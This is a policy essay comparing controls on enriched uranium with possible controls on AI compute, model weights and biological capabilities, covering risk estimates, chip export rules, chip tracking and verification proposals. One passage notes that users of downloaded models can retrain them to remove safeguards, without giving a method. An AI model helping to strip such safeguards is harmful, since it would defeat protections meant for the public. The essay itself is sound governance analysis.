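**0.5²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,050,000**

If the chance of getting past each obstacle is one in three, the chance of getting past all twenty falls to about one in 3.5 billion. Multiplying the chances is valid only if getting past one obstacle doesn't change the chance of getting past the next. But a group skilled enough to get past the first ten would probably do well at the eleventh. Suppose one group in ten is very capable and has a 90% chance at each obstacle, while the other nine have about 46%. The average at each obstacle is still 50%, but the capable group would get past all twenty about 12% of the time. The average for the ten groups is then about 1.2%, which is more than ten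 thousand times Mueller's figure for a 50% chance at each obstacle.

He accepts that his obstacles may not be strictly independent, but argues that the odds would still be tiny if the lower figure were raised a thousandfold. The example shows that a thousandfold increase may not be enough. The result also depends on how many obstacles he divides the plot into. With ten obstacles at 50% each, the odds would be about one in a thousand. Levi was wary of putting numbers on the whole question for similar reasons.

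Bunn's formula is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting attacks. On his assumptions, better security at nuclear sites would cut the ten-year risk from 29% to 14%. He calculates that a moderately successful counter-terrorism campaign would cut it to 9.4%, but the printed calculation applies one of the reductions twice, and the corrected figure is about 15%. Securing material and pursuing terrorists would therefore reduce the risk by about the same amount, so his published figures understate the value of the controls relative to counter-terrorism.

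### What three decades without an attack can prove

Thirty years have passed since groups with nuclear ambitions first became a serious worry. If the risk stayed the same throughout, the chance of seeing no attack would be:

| Risk per decade | Calculation | Chance of no attack in three decades |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50³ | 12.5% |
| 29% | 0.71³ | About 36% |
| 1% | 0.99³ | About 97% |

The highest estimates of the risk fit the record poorly. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear weapons, calculated that this meant nearly 90% over ten years, but suggested that the true figure was about ten times lower because nuclear material was so hard to get. If Garwin had been right, the chance of reaching the end of 2026 without an attack would have been between 1% and 2%.

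A risk of 50% per decade looks unlikely but not absurd. Allison defended his forecast by comparing it to a coin toss, where a single tails is almost no evidence about the coin. He then forecast odds of 51% or more for an attack by the end of 2024, and again none occurred. Even if he had the odds right, both periods would pass without an attack about a quarter of the time. Still, someone who began by thinking risks of 50%, 29% and 1% per decade equally likely should by now give them probabilities of about 9%, 25% and 67%.

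Three decades without nuclear terrorism don't prove Mueller right either. The chance of such a record would be almost 100% if the risk were one in a million per decade and 97% if it were 1%, so the period is too short to distinguish between the two.

Counting years without an attack also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because only actual attempts test the controls. With Bunn's inputs, there is about a 71% chance that none of six serious attempts would lead to an attack, and about a 26% chance that none would even obtain material. If there have been only a handful of attempts, the record provides little evidence of how good the controls are.

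The absence of nuclear terrorist attacks is weak evidence that controls prevented them. Strong controls may have stopped determined terrorists, but the absence of attacks would be equally likely if hardly any terrorists were interested. To separate these explanations, researchers need cases where controls differed but terrorists' aims were the same, and such cases are scarce.

A low risk can still justify spending. Bunn guessed that a nuclear attack would cost $4 trillion, so a 1% chance per decade means an expected loss of $4 billion a year. The United States budgeted about $2.5 billion for its core nuclear non-proliferation programmes in 2025, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. By Bunn's figure, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of an attack by about 0.6 percentage points a decade. At Mueller's odds, the benefit from preventing terrorism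 alone would not cover the spending.

### Recent assessments

The National Academies spent 18 months on their 2024 study and saw classified information, but did not estimate the probability of an attack. They did not foresee an imminent attack with a nuclear weapon, but thought the number and variety of groups that might want nuclear or radiological weapons was probably growing. They credited international programmes with preventing a successful attack so far, but worried that the partnerships behind those programmes had weakened, especially with Russia. They also warned that intelligence agencies might be slower to notice a terrorist plot because they now concentrate on rival powers.

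The following year Roecker of NTI went further, calling the threat "much more complicated". He cites extremists who want to hasten the collapse of society, governments that arm militias they do not fully control, and the spread of nuclear power to inexperienced countries. He also thinks artificial intelligence could help a group learn how to build a crude nuclear device. Members of one American group, the Atomwaffen Division, expressed interest in nuclear weapons, and some planned to attack a power station in Florida.

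Much of this evidence is about violence in general. The plan to attack a power station was for sabotage, which doesn't require HEU, and expressing interest in a weapon falls far short of trying to buy one. Roecker also points to the sophistication of the attacks by Hamas on Israel in October 2023 and by an ISIS affiliate on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024. Those attackers clearly wanted to kill many people, but they did so with conventional weapons, roughly as a sceptic would predict.

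*Dispelling Overblown Security Risks of Nuclear Exports* (2026), published by the Energy for Growth Hub, a research group that promotes energy for developing countries, makes the sceptical case. It counts 91 terrorist incidents against nuclear-industry targets from 1970 to 2020, with 19 casualties and no release of radiation. It argues that terrorists who captured a small reactor could not safely remove the fuel or turn it into a weapon. This argument is convincing for fuel in a working reactor, but it does not cover fresh fuel, or HEU at military sites and research reactors.

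None of these assessments contains new public evidence that a group is close to obtaining HEU. The warnings are based mainly on weaker cooperation and a wider range of possible attackers. Both could raise the risk for years before anyone outside government saw any sign of it.

### Which controls have the best evidence

The case that controls have prevented nuclear terrorism is strongest for removing HEU, because it does not depend on guessing what terrorists want. It is next strongest for better security at Russian sites. In his 2008 testimony to the US Senate, *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn said that the difference at many sites since 1994 was "like night and day". Seizures of kilogram quantities of HEU stopped at about the time the improvements began. But Russia's economy also recovered, which gave staff less reason to steal, and nobody can say exactly how much of the change was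 due to better security.

There is some statistical support too. *Atoms for Terror* (2013), a study of nuclear and radiological terrorism from 1992 to 2006, found more incidents in countries with larger nuclear programmes and fewer in those with better nuclear security and less corruption. It covers only incidents short of catastrophe, because no catastrophic ones have occurred. Measures that prevent a minor theft may not stop a well-organised group.

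The evidence for precise accounting comes mostly from cases where it was missing, such as the Podolsk theft. Mueller thinks a reliable inventory may matter almost as much as guards, because if a theft were reported at once, police everywhere would look for the thieves. That is plausible, but there is no known case of an inventory stopping a terrorist plot. The argument that governments can be deterred rests on good data about ordinary attacks, extrapolated to nuclear ones. Stings have caught sellers with real HEU, but Mueller doubts that stings are necessary because they have turned up so little material.

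Licensing, export controls and safeguards are difficult to judge separately. They limit how many places hold weapons-usable material, which helps every other control, but there is no known case in which one of them stopped a terrorist group from getting material.

The case that controls have prevented nuclear terrorism is weakest for radiation detectors at borders. Allison counts 1,300 at American ports and lists them among the improvements since 2001, but Bunn expects border controls to have at most a modest effect.

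## Can AI be controlled as enriched uranium is?

Controls on enriched uranium rely on the fact that a nuclear weapon needs a material that few plants can make and nobody can copy. Leaders of AI companies have nevertheless looked to the nuclear system as a model. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also cited the agency as an example.

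For the model to fit, something in AI has to play the part of uranium. The usual candidate is computing power, or "compute".

### Chips as uranium, data centres as enrichment plants

Developers train an AI model by running a program on huge amounts of text and other data. The program adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights are the finished model. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, often for months.

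*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares AI chips with uranium in detail. An enrichment plant turns uranium ore into a low-enriched or highly enriched product, much as a data centre uses chips to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, outsiders can monitor them, and their products have peaceful and harmful uses.

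The analogy with uranium is inexact, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Training a model does not use up the chips, so a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. The data is like the uranium fed into the centrifuge, and the trained model is like the enriched uranium that comes out. Governments control enrichment plants and guard the uranium they produce, but for AI, guarding the trained model is much harder than controlling the chips.

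Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could track chips from the factory to the data centre, using serial numbers and inspections. They also give the nuclear system some credit for the absence of nuclear terrorism, but this is weak evidence that the system works, since so few groups have tried. Export controls did delay the nuclear programmes of states such as Libya, which is a better reason to take the comparison seriously.

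### Six tests

Sastry and colleagues think compute is a good target for controls because officials can detect it, deny people access to it and measure it, and because very few companies supply it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adds two tests, drawn from a study of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. The first is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, which determines how much inspectors need to see. The second is how deeply the technology is built into armed forces and the economy, which determines how many other secrets inspectors would learn.

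| Test | Enriched uranium | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Can officials detect it? | Mostly: large plants, and material that emits radiation | Large data centres, yes; a crate of chips, hardly |
| Can they deny access to it? | Yes, if the guards and accounts are good | Partly: smugglers move chips, and users can rent them from abroad |
| Can they measure it? | Yes, in kilograms and percentage of uranium-235 | Yes, in chips and calculations, but the link to capability keeps changing |
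| Do a few suppliers control it? | Yes for commercial enrichment, though several states built their own plants | Yes, more than for uranium |
| Can observers tell military from civilian use? | With difficulty | With difficulty |
| Is it confined to a small part of the economy? | Yes | No |

The feature of compute that most favors control is its concentrated supply. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers, whereas some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the best chips, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can supply.

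Chips emit no radiation, so customs officers will find them harder to spot than nuclear material. This difference matters more for inspections than for border checks, because radiation detectors at borders are among the nuclear controls with the weakest evidence that they work. An IAEA inspector can measure a container's radiation to check that it holds the uranium the operator declared, but no comparable instrument shows what a chip was calculating last month.

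Telling military from civilian use is hard for both technologies, because the same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or weapons material. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections anyway because nuclear sites are isolated. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear companies, but they mentioned no security risk beyond the civil nuclear programme. A visitor to a large data centre, by contrast, might learn about commercial products, intelligence work and military planning at once.

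Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They put five technologies in it, including drones and cyber weapons, and found only one agreement covering any of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. They expect AI to end up in the dead zone too. Their appendix gives semiconductors and high-performance computers the same scores, though only as a quick illustration. They left these out of the study itself because they are not weapons, and they note that states never had much reason to limit them.

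This forecast is discouraging, but it concerns treaties between rivals. It has less bearing on national licensing, because a government can inspect a company on its own territory without exposing anything to an adversary.

### Is AI too useful, and too varied, for nuclear-style rules?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American specialists in military technology, reject the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They point out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses across the economy. They also argue that AI has no input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium, because smugglers get chips past the controls, competitors will eventually learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number needed.

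Supporters of compute controls can answer part of this by narrowing the target. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing and control only chips designed for AI data centres, much as the graded approach does for small amounts of uranium. The rules would then not affect most businesses that use AI. But narrower rules also miss more, and Sastry and colleagues concede that a specialised model that needs little computing could still be dangerous.

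Horowitz and Kahn argue that a country with one crude nuclear weapon is in a completely different position from a country with none, whereas a slightly worse AI model is only slightly less useful. Denying a rival the best chips therefore leaves it with most of the benefits of AI. They allow that a superintelligent system might be an exception. Their argument is strong against any plan to keep AI in general away from a country, but weaker against a plan to limit one dangerous ability, because then it matters whether a model has that ability at all.

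Röhrlich argues that most proliferation crises were disputes over where the line between safe and dangerous uses of nuclear technology lay, and that negotiators settled it over many years. The 20% threshold supports this, since it was a compromise. Röhrlich is responding to the common complaint that AI has no clear line of the kind nuclear technology has.

### Thresholds that age

The uranium threshold has stayed useful for seventy years, but a threshold for AI can become outdated quickly. Regulators who want one usually count the calculations used in training. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that this number is fixed, while the computing used for leading models has doubled about every six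 months. The threshold therefore covers more and more models, including some that are no longer remarkable.

Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. Suppose they halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then need, after four years:

**10²⁶ ÷ 2⁴ ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations**

That is below the European threshold, although the model would be just as capable. The amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb doesn't shrink like this, so the IAEA has been able to use the same threshold of 25 kilograms for decades.

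Developers can also get around a limit on the number of operations used in training by building on an existing model, or by letting a model do more computing when it answers a question. Regulators can revise the limit, as the AI Act allows. Counting operations is still an easy way to decide which models to examine more closely, and it can be done before training finishes, but a model below the limit is not necessarily safe.

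### American chip controls in practice

US export controls on AI chips come closer than any other policy to treating compute like uranium. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and its controls also cover the machines that make them.

US export controls on AI have changed often. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes a January 2025 rule that required licences for chip exports worldwide and, for the first time, controlled the weights of some unpublished AI models. The Trump administration scrapped it that May. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that officials would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China with case-by-case review. Its conditions resemble those on uranium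 exports. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group can change its guidelines only by unanimous agreement, which makes them slow to improve but also hard for one government to abandon. Chip controls depend much more on the current view in Washington. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that reversals in US chip policy have made it hard for allies in the supply chain to plan.

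Chip smuggling is reportedly widespread, and Chatham House mentions allegations that Malaysia and Singapore serve as grey markets for China. Smuggled chips arrive ready to use, whereas the Khan network's customers still had to turn thousands of parts into a working enrichment plant.

American officials have tried to stop Chinese companies from buying advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains guidance from May 2026 confirming that a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever its data centre is. Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. A uranium buyer has to take delivery, but an AI developer in Beijing can use chips in another country over the internet. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies,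 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

In one respect a rented chip is easier to control than a sold one, because the owner can see who the customer is and cut off the service. Ansari rates this control among the few that governments could use today. A customer can still split the work among several providers or move to a country with looser rules.

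Chatham House thinks that a policy centred on hardware no longer suits AI. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which made a competitive model cheaply through better engineering. Evidence from later in the year suggests that chips still matter a good deal. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Moonshot has an interest in how Washington sees the rule, but a company that had overcome the shortage through better engineering would have less to fear from losing that access.

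### Tracking a chip after the sale

Once an exporter has shipped a chip, its government usually does not know where the chip goes next. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, is meant to fix this. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the methods the bill would allow: data centre inspections, company declarations, or signals from the chip that reveal its approximate location.

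The signals work by timing. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded question and measures how long the answer takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within:

**300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres**

Using several such computers in different places makes the possible area much smaller. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The American chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him they could do it.

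Congress now looks likely to pass some version of the Chip Security Act. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed a set of chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The negotiated text of the annual defence bill, released five days later, includes the act, but both chambers still have to vote on the bill (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026).

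*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) identifies a weakness in the version of the act that a House committee approved in March. That version mentioned only "periodic" audits, which would give a smuggler time to bring the chips back before the auditors came. Rehman is a blogger without legal training, but the Additional Protocol allows short-notice nuclear inspections for the same reason. The March text also gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let officials choose location signals instead of audits.

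Knowing a chip's location would make smuggling riskier. It would not show what the chip was doing, or for whom, so the government would still need the rule on remote access.

### An "IAEA for AI"

Export controls don't limit the country that imposes them. If the United States and China ever agreed to restrain their own AI development, each would want proof that the other was complying, which an "IAEA for AI" could provide. Most proposals describe an international body that would set safety standards and check on the largest projects.

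In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) warns against expecting too much of such an agency. The IAEA can inspect and report, but only governments can punish. Iran accepted extensive inspections in a 2015 agreement, but the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Wasil still sees value in temporary agreements if researchers use the time to make advanced AI safer. The value of a delay in AI depends on how people use it, whereas a delay for uranium is mostly useful in itself.

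Most researchers who have studied the matter don't want to copy the IAEA wholesale. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The common objections are that software spreads and changes faster than nuclear material, that private companies dominate AI, and that governments disagree about the danger. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because nuclear failures are instructive. In 1946 the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. China might well see a cap on AI training the same way if an American company was ahead when it took effect.

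The works on domestic safety rules are among the more hopeful that Hatz reviewed. One recommends requiring developers to show that their risks are acceptably low before they proceed, as applicants for a nuclear licence must. This part of the nuclear system seems to transfer best to AI, because it requires only a company that the regulator can identify and a government willing to refuse permission, not a scarce material.

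Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, went through 24 of the agency's tools and looked for an AI equivalent of each. The paper discusses three at length:

| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of published information | Shared database of news, research papers, company statements and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary extra reporting by states | Developers publish more about their computing, tests and incidents | Medium |
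| Itemised list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

The tool at the bottom most resembles uranium accounting. Krawec rates it low because nobody has the authority to demand the lists, which is more a political obstacle than a technical one. The easiest tool to copy is a well-organised collection of public documents. It would be worth having, but it could not reveal a project whose owners kept it secret.

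In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined the compliance rules of 33 arms control treaties. Countries in two-party treaties nearly always inspect each other, whereas treaties with many members use a permanent body about half the time. For AI, the researchers favour a new body that would monitor power use and chip sales continuously and send inspectors automatically when something looked wrong, so that no government had to accuse a powerful rival. Recruiting inspectors would be difficult because AI companies pay much more. The researchers put an international inspector's pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for a senior engineer at a leading AI company.

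The inspectors would also need instruments that mostly don't exist yet. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six independent ways to check compliance:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
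- ordinary intelligence work

The three methods that rely on people could start fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. The technical ones need years of research before a state could trust them. Ansari rated 20 hardware controls and similarly found that those a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters on the chips, are among the least developed. By one estimate he cites, the meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and four more years to spread widely enough.

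Better instruments might not be enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. To check a declaration, inspectors would need details of the chips, their connections and their workload. The same details could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing and how its best laboratory works, and AI tools would make it easier to extract such secrets from harmless-looking data. A government that feared this would restrict access, leaving doubts about compliance that opponents at home would use to demand more access.

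Daley also warns that no instrument can determine how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

Inspectors would have less time to catch a violation with AI than with uranium. Governments can still look for missing uranium after inspectors report a loss. But if inspectors discovered an illegal training run a month after it ended, the developer might already have copied the model to a dozen places.

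### Secret knowledge and copied models

Governments tried to control nuclear knowledge as well as nuclear material. The US Atomic Energy Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and its use to produce energy. Such information is called "born secret" because, unless the government has released it, it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person doesn't work for the government and has never seen a secret document. Passing on Restricted Data with intent to harm the United States can bring a life sentence.

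The law has protected some industrial details. In 2001 the US government classified parts of a laser enrichment process that a private Australian company had developed and that Global Laser Enrichment now plans to use in Kentucky. The law has been less effective at protecting general ideas. In 1979 the government persuaded a court to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The limits of secrecy were already clear in the 1960s, when an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Within three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible.

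These leaks did not lead to terrorist bombs, because a design is useless without the material. Building a bomb also takes hands-on skill. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers for a 1995 study and concluded that much of the designers' knowledge came from practice and had never been written down. Soviet scientists had detailed information from a spy at Los Alamos but still took four years after the war to test a weapon, although a shortage of uranium explains part of the delay.

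This protection is less certain against states. The scientist Scott Kemp studied centrifuge programmes in twenty countries and concluded in 2014 that many governments could develop the machines without foreign help. The skill required is a much higher barrier for a small group in hiding than for a state with engineers and ten years to do the work.

Someone with a weapon design must still build the weapon, but a file of model weights is a finished product that already contains whatever skill the model has. Sastry and colleagues call this a significant limit to the uranium analogy. Someone with moderate expertise who obtains the weights can use the model without training it, so controls on the chips needed for training would not stop them.

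The file is also easy to carry. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The accounting that protects uranium would not reveal a theft, because the thief takes a copy and the records of stock, receipts and shipments would still balance.

Companies can still protect unreleased weights with measures used for nuclear material, such as access limits, two-person rules and staff checks. Insiders pose much the same danger as at a nuclear plant. But these measures have to work every time, because nobody can reliably recover stolen weights. Dozens of countries have given up HEU or plutonium, which was shipped or flown out, but no similar operation could remove a model from the computers of everyone who had downloaded it.

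Many developers publish their models' weights. American law has largely left this unregulated, and even the January 2025 rule, since abandoned, exempted published models. The Nuclear Suppliers Group makes a similar exception for information in the public domain. That exception adds little risk for nuclear exports, because anyone who reads a published paper still needs the equipment and the uranium.

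Developers who keep their weights secret still sell access to their models, and a competitor can train a weaker model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that an American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had been catching up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one of several factors. Uranium has no equivalent, because nobody can make reactor fuel by buying electricity from a nuclear power station.

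### Slowing a rival and stopping a terrorist

On 3 December 2026 the best model that anyone could download, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates this gap from benchmark scores. The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Companies also have stronger models they have not released.

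A lead of half a year may have some value if the aim is to slow a rival state. The government that is ahead can find and repair weaknesses in its own computer systems first, and chip controls may lengthen its lead by forcing Chinese companies to train fewer models. Controls can slow a rival even if they leak, as controls on enrichment technology did.

Terrorists need only one model that is good enough for their purpose, even if it is behind the frontier, and once somebody publishes it they can keep it permanently. A three-month gap would therefore delay a group by only three months. The chip controls under discussion would hardly affect such a group, because they apply to large exports and to training runs on thousands of chips, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips. The largest models still need expensive hardware, which a group could rent, and smaller ones run on an ordinary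 computer.

Limiting enrichment plants helps keep weapons material from both countries and terrorist groups. With AI, a control aimed at countries can make the technology easier for such groups to obtain. A Chinese company that publishes its model's weights makes them available to every country and group. American export controls may encourage this, since a developer short of chips has less capacity to sell access to its models and more reason to let others run them.

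The remaining measures apply closer to the point of use. Companies that host a model can refuse dangerous requests and check who their customers are, but users of a downloaded copy can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Developers can test a model before publishing it and withhold it if it would give serious help to an attacker, but one careless developer in any country can defeat this by publishing a similarly capable model. Defenders can also use the time before a dangerous ability becomes freely available to prepare for it. Six months is long enough to fix much vulnerable software, though far too short to replace it all.

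### "Easy nukes"

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what governments would have had to do if nuclear weapons had needed no scarce material. In his imagined scenario, which he calls "easy nukes", physicists in the 1930s found a way to release nuclear energy with common household materials, so almost anyone could destroy a city.

Secrecy would eventually fail, because other scientists would make the same discovery. Governments could not lock up the ingredients, because every home would have them. Deterrence would fail against people who did not mind dying. Even if only one person in ten million wanted to commit mass murder, a world of 8 billion people would contain 800 of them.

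Bostrom considers three measures that might still work. Governments could try to stop the research before anyone made the discovery, but they would have to know what to forbid. They could try to reduce the number of people with murderous aims, but even a large reduction would leave some. That leaves policing thorough enough to catch nearly everyone who starts to build a weapon, in every country, since one lax state would endanger the rest. To show what this might involve, he describes a world where everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officials watch for suspicious behaviour. He recognises the danger that a government would abuse such a system.

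The story shows how much the prevention of nuclear terrorism depends on the scarcity of enriched uranium. Because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium, governments can guard a limited number of buildings and leave the rest of the population alone. By an accident of physics, the difficult step in making a bomb is one that states can control.

AI is somewhere between the two cases. Training a leading model still takes a huge number of scarce chips, so governments can watch a small number of companies and data centres. But this scarcity is temporary for any particular ability, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and it ends at once when someone publishes the model's weights. To control the model after that, a government would have to monitor ordinary computers, and would soon be building something like the surveillance system Bostrom describes. Sastry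 and colleagues recommend using the period of scarcity to develop defences.

The harm from losing control of an AI model depends on what else its user needs. An attack on a computer network may require nothing more, but a nuclear weapon requires HEU or plutonium, however good the model's advice is. If AI makes the expertise easier to get, as Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative fears, guarding and accounting for that material will matter more than before. For biological weapons, the harm depends on whether any ingredient, such as made-to-order DNA, is nearly as hard to get as enriched uranium.

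## Can biological capabilities be controlled as enriched uranium is?

No ingredient of a biological weapon is as hard to get as enriched uranium. Governments have therefore spread their efforts over several things, none of which suits control as well as uranium does:

| What governments could control | Is it scarce? | Can officials count it? | Is it hard to copy? | Closest nuclear control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
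| Dangerous organisms | A few are; most occur in nature | Vials, yes; their contents, not usefully | No, they reproduce | Licences, guards and staff vetting |
| Made-to-order DNA | No, but specialised companies make most of it | Yes, order by order | The design is easy to copy; the DNA takes a supplier or a special machine | The seller's duty to check the buyer |
| Equipment | Mostly not | Yes | Fairly | Export controls on dual-use goods |
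| Data and AI models | The most sensitive data are | Hardly | No | Secrecy rules for weapons information |
| Skill | Yes | No | Yes, it takes years to learn | Part 810, which limits American technical help abroad |

The physicist Christopher Chyba compared nuclear and biological arms control in the magazine *Arms Control Today* in 2006. He saw no bottleneck in biology comparable to making HEU or plutonium. The tools were getting cheaper and more powerful and were spreading through ordinary science and business to people with no connection to a government. He thought the problem was more like computer hacking than nuclear weapons.

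Twenty years later, that comparison holds up well. The main exception is made-to-order DNA, which many laboratories buy from companies that can review orders before filling them.

### Why an organism is unlike uranium

A stock of HEU doesn't grow, so someone who steals a gram would need tens of thousands more to reach the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. A biologist can grow more of a living organism from a small sample, so no similar threshold applies, and a theft may leave the owner with as much as before. The accountants' equation of stock, receipts and shipments doesn't work for organisms, because they can multiply as well as move.

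HEU also comes only from enrichment plants, whereas most dangerous organisms live in the wild. In 2024, US laboratories reported finding a listed organism or toxin in 1,484 samples, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2025), the government's register of dangerous organisms. More than 800 of the samples came from human patients.

Smallpox and rinderpest, a cattle disease, are exceptions because they no longer occur in nature. Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially keep the smallpox virus. Governments have been destroying their remaining stocks of rinderpest, much as they have been removing HEU from research reactors. But before Britain's Pirbright Institute destroyed its rinderpest samples in 2019, its scientists recorded the virus's complete genetic sequences. Someone could try to recreate the virus from those sequences, whereas diluted HEU leaves no comparable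 record.

Medical needs also make biological capabilities harder to control. Isotope producers could switch from HEU to LEU at modest cost and with little effect on hospitals, but laboratories that diagnose or treat a disease often have to handle the organism that causes it. Some can use a weakened strain, the closest biological equivalent to LEU, and the American government exempts such strains from its rules if it judges them harmless enough. In 2024 it received one new exemption request, which it refused.

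### The Select Agent Program

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection, using the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. In 1996 Congress required laboratories to register before sending or receiving dangerous organisms, and after the attacks of 2001 it extended the rules to possession.

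The Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together, is now the closest biological counterpart to nuclear licensing. It covers listed "select agents and toxins," including Ebola virus, the bacteria that cause anthrax, and ricin. A laboratory that wants to hold one must register, name the people who will have access, describe the work, and pass an inspection. It must normally renew its registration every three years.

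The select agent program controls transfers more strictly than nuclear law does. A company selling enriched uranium checks the buyer's licence itself, but a laboratory sending a select agent needs government approval for each shipment, and only a registered laboratory may receive it.

The FBI checks everyone who applies for access against official records and repeats the check every three years. The latest annual figures are for 2024:

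| Select Agent Program, 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230 |
| People approved for access | 8,902 |
| People barred after an FBI check | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Transfers approved | 231 |
| Thefts reported | 0 |
| Losses reported | 9 |
| Accidental releases reported | 273 |

Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping errors, such as staff using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. In the ninth, the laboratory found the missing material. Most of the releases happened at unregistered laboratories, where staff may handle a patient's sample before anyone knows what is in it. Nobody fell ill as a result.

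The absence of thefts is weaker evidence than an intact inventory of HEU would be. An inspector can weigh uranium and compare the result with the books, but someone could take a sample of a living organism without removing a vial. The program therefore depends heavily on the honesty of nearly 9,000 people, whom the FBI checks by searching electronic records. Of the 18 people it ruled out in 2024, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious criminal convictions and three used illegal drugs. A records check is a sensible minimum, but it would not detect someone with a clean past and bad intentions.

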